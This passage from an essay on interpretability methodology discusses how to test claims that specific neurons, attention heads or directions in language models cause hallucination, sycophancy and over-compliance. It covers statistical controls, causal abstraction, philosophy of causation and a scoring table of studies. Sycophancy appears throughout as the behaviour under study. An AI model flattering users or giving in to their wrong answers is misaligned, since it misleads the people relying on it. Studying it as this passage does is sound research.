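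In one experiment, probes on the language model BERT did better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer. But a statistical test could not distinguish their results at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. The same check would be easy to add to the H-Neuron work. If a probe on a randomised copy detected wrong answers equally well, the signal would probably come from the words in the answers, such as rare names, rather than from anything the model had learned.

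Testing many neurons creates the salmon problem. If no neuron in Gemma 3 4B had any effect, testing all 348,160 separately at the 0.05 level would still produce about 17,400 false positives. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which would require about seven million random sets under the formula above. It is much easier to choose a set of neurons using one collection of questions and test it once on another. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could develop better methods for screening thousands of neurons, and notes that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

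Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the number of test questions. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result says that the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured average with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of questions. At 95% confidence, 500 questions give a margin of about 6 percentage points, and a margin of 2 points takes about 4,600. Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions per condition to study effects of 0.9 and 2.4 points. The formula is cautious, however, and comparing two conditions on the same questions usually gives a narrower margin. Asiaee's preferred method needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in several tests, and it stays valid if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. The ordinary formula does not.

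Asiaee also shows how much a score can depend on the intervention. When the experiment swapped each retained unit with a probability of 10%, one simplified version of an image classifier agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. Agreement fell to 68.9% when the probability was 50%. A study that scales neurons should likewise report results at several strengths, including some within the neurons' ordinary range.

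Another problem arises when the prompt has little effect. Suppose that on one question the prompt's effect is 0.50 and a swap removes 0.10, and on another the effect is 0.01 and the swap removes 0.02. The shares of the effect removed are 0.2 and 2.0, which average 1.1. Adding up the effects before dividing gives a much more sensible share of 0.12 / 0.51, or 0.24. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced most of the extremely bad scores for individual sentences to this cause. For one sentence, a circuit's recovery missed its ideal value of 1 by about 80.

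### Better comparisons

Random neurons are a weak control for neurons chosen by a probe, because most neurons carry little information about the behaviour. In addition to their five-step protocol, Cavus and colleagues propose drawing the control from neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but they have not yet tried this. If the correlated neurons had the same effect as H-Neurons, the effect would depend on the signal they share rather than on the particular list. If they had no effect, that would strengthen the case that the selected neurons do something with the signal that the others do not.

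The list of other abilities to measure should include those closely related to the behaviour. A less sycophantic model should still accept a correct objection, and a less compliant one should still follow reasonable instructions. The list should also include general text prediction, because *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a vector that improves one behaviour may make the output less coherent or unintentionally activate a correlated feature. Researchers should settle the list before the experiment, since existing work, according to Barez and colleagues, often reports carefully selected examples and omits obvious baselines.

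New phrasings are a harder test than new questions. Wu, Tonin and Cevher looked for the circuits that GPT-2 Small uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, patching in a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another. A better scoring method made circuits more stable when the researchers resampled sentences from the same template, but it didn't remove the differences between templates.

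They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This may be too pessimistic for larger components such as attention heads. In Chen and colleagues' study of stated opinions, eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama stayed the same across several quite different formats. Individual connections in a small model could easily vary more than attention heads in a larger one.

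Averages over mixed prompts can hide such differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) combined two tasks that a model handles in different ways, and existing methods returned a single circuit for both. A high recovery score therefore does not guarantee a single mechanism, and studies should report results for each kind of prompt separately. A circuit can also look faithful on the data used to find it and still fail to generalise, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that every confirmed claim should have to pass tests on unfamiliar inputs, and that researchers should publish machine-readable results so that others can recompute the scores.

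Neurons in one model have no obvious counterparts in another, so a replication in a second model has to repeat the selection procedure. Within a model, repeating the selection on resampled data shows whether the procedure picks the same neurons each time. Both checks are needed, because a procedure could pick a stable set in each model and the sets could still have opposite effects. The attention heads Pandey selected had opposite effects in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B.

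Comparing an intervention with a plain instruction mostly helps judge the intervention's practical importance, since even a small effect can be causal. In the "Are you sure?" experiment by Genadi and colleagues, telling Llama-3.2-3B to stay truthful prevented about half as many reversals as steering its attention heads did. It would be useful to test whether one sentence in the prompt changes compliance more than scaling H-Neurons does.

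Finally, the test should use replies that the model writes itself. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's swap experiment measured the model's preference between stored answers. That preference can shift without changing what the model writes, and a small shift at the first word can change the whole reply. But free text has to be scored by a judge, and if the judge is another language model, people should check a sample of its scores.

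### Causal abstraction

Swap experiments are more informative when researchers first specify what the swapped components are supposed to represent. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalises this requirement. It defines an explanation as a simple algorithm plus a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The explanation is correct if changing the network and making the corresponding change to the algorithm produce matching results.

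Suppose the proposed algorithm for sycophancy has two variables: whether the user has stated a wrong answer, and whether the model's confidence in the right answer is low. The model agrees with the user only if both are true. Suppose also that a study claims four attention heads represent the first variable.

| Prompt | User has stated a wrong answer | Model is unsure | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Gives in |
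| 2 | No | Yes | Correct |
| 3 | Yes | No | Correct |

If we copy the four heads' outputs from prompt 2 into prompt 1, the algorithm predicts a correct reply. If we copy them from prompt 3 into prompt 2, the algorithm predicts that the model will give in, even though the model answered both prompts correctly on its own. The second prediction is a much stricter test, because heads that only carried the model's final answer would bring a correct answer from prompt 3, and the model would not give in.

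Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network does what the algorithm predicts. If 90 of 100 swaps match, it is 0.9. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as aiming for approximate abstraction, so researchers do not expect a perfect score. More broadly, Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the quantity they are estimating, the interventions it covers, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot exclude.

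### What makes a cause a good explanation?

These tests depend on an interventionist idea of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. This standard is easy to meet, since even the keystone units whose removal stops a model from answering anything would count as causes of both its true and false answers.

Woodward distinguishes causes by their stability and specificity. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change, which is why it should be tested on new phrasings and tasks. A cause is specific in one sense if it affects few other things, and in another if different values of the cause produce different values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial, unlike its power switch, is specific in the second sense because each position selects a station.

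*Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses the second meaning to clarify the distinction between instructive and permissive causes in biology. A protein may trigger the development of a whole body part without determining its form, in which case it permits the process but does not instruct it. Keystone units look permissive in this sense. Opinion heads may be instructive, which we can test by replacing their outputs for "I believe the answer is B" with their outputs for "I believe the answer is C". If the heads are instructive, the model should then choose C.

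In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that interventionism does not settle the right level of explanation. She argues that it favours explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. The objection applies to language models, where interventions on neurons, heads and directions can all change sycophancy, but the interventionist definition of a cause doesn't determine which gives the best explanation. Compactness and stability across prompts are reasonable grounds for choosing, but researchers have to argue for them separately.

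### Several explanations can pass every test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

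They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to map them onto the network's activations. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

We can't assume that large language models are equally ambiguous. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, and language models learn a vast number of tasks. But the number rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The researchers reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why.

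*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler case. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does keeping only B. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

A different experiment does help. With an input of 0, forcing B to 1 changes the real network's output to 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts no change, so it fails. Forcing A to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that includes only B, which leaves only the explanation that includes both. When neurons are redundant, researchers therefore need a wider range of interventions, because a larger sample of the same ones will not help. When the evidence can't separate the remaining explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For H-Neurons, that would mean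 publishing the alternative lists of neurons along with the one that the probe happened to select.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds that none meets all three criteria. It rates probing as reproducible. For H-Neurons, the probe's accuracy is reproducible, but the list of neurons is much less so.

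### When is control enough?

Some researchers doubt that a unique mechanism is worth looking for. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic position that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model. Joshi and colleagues note a similar shift in interpretability towards judging methods by measurable results.

This is right for detection. A probe that flags false answers is useful if it works on the answers people will use it to check, even if hundreds of other sets of neurons would also work. It is also right for many uses of steering. If an intervention reduces flattery and unwarranted agreement across a wide range of conversations and doesn't make the model worse at other things, a developer has little reason to care whether it acts on the direction that normally produces sycophancy.

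Claims made from the pragmatic position still have to pass most of the tests in this section. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no random comparison or measure of uncertainty. Control also has to hold for untested phrasings, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher's results give some reason to doubt that it will.

Evidence of control does not show that a behaviour is gone. If a developer silences 35 neurons and false answers become rarer on a benchmark, other neurons may still produce them on different questions. Claims about where hallucination comes from in training, or about whether hallucination and sycophancy share a mechanism, need evidence of mediation, not just control, because they are about what the model does without intervention.

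### How the main studies score

In the table below, "met" means a study, or a later repeat of it, ran a suitable test in at least one model and got a supporting result. "Failed" means the result went against the claim, and "untested" means the test was either not run or lacked a necessary control. Necessity requires more than half of the behaviour to disappear, and sufficiency requires more than half to remain.

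Some marks need an explanation:

- H-Neurons pass the test of generality only as predictors, and only on factual questions. They fail to change factual errors because the repeats found no reduction when they silenced the neurons, although those tests could have missed a small effect.
- H-Neurons are not necessary for over-compliance, since Nguyen's model still followed misleading passages 64.2% of the time with them silenced.
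- The opinion heads pass the test of generality for stated opinions only.
- Genadi and colleagues' steering fails on generality because its advantage over a random direction almost vanished for Gemma on a second benchmark.
- The persona direction fails on sufficiency because keeping only its coordinate preserves about 40% of the effect that the whole layer-20 activation carries. It fails on uniqueness because Kelkar and colleagues found that very different directions also reduce sycophancy.

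| Finding | Predicts | Changes | Necessary | Sufficient | Mediates | Specific | Only set | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Neurons and factual errors (Gao and colleagues, with repeats) | Met | Failed | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed | Met |
| H-Neurons and over-compliance (Gao and colleagues, Nguyen) | Untested | Met | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
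| Retrained units and sycophancy (O'Brien and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed | Failed |
| Opinion heads and stated opinions (Chen and colleagues) | Untested | Met | Met | Untested | Met | Untested | Untested | Met |
| Steered heads and "Are you sure?" (Genadi and colleagues) | Met | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed |
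| Heads shared with "lying" (Pandey) | Untested | Met | Failed | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed |
| Persona direction and instructed sycophancy (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu) | Untested | Met | Failed | Failed | Met (30%) | Untested | Failed | Untested |
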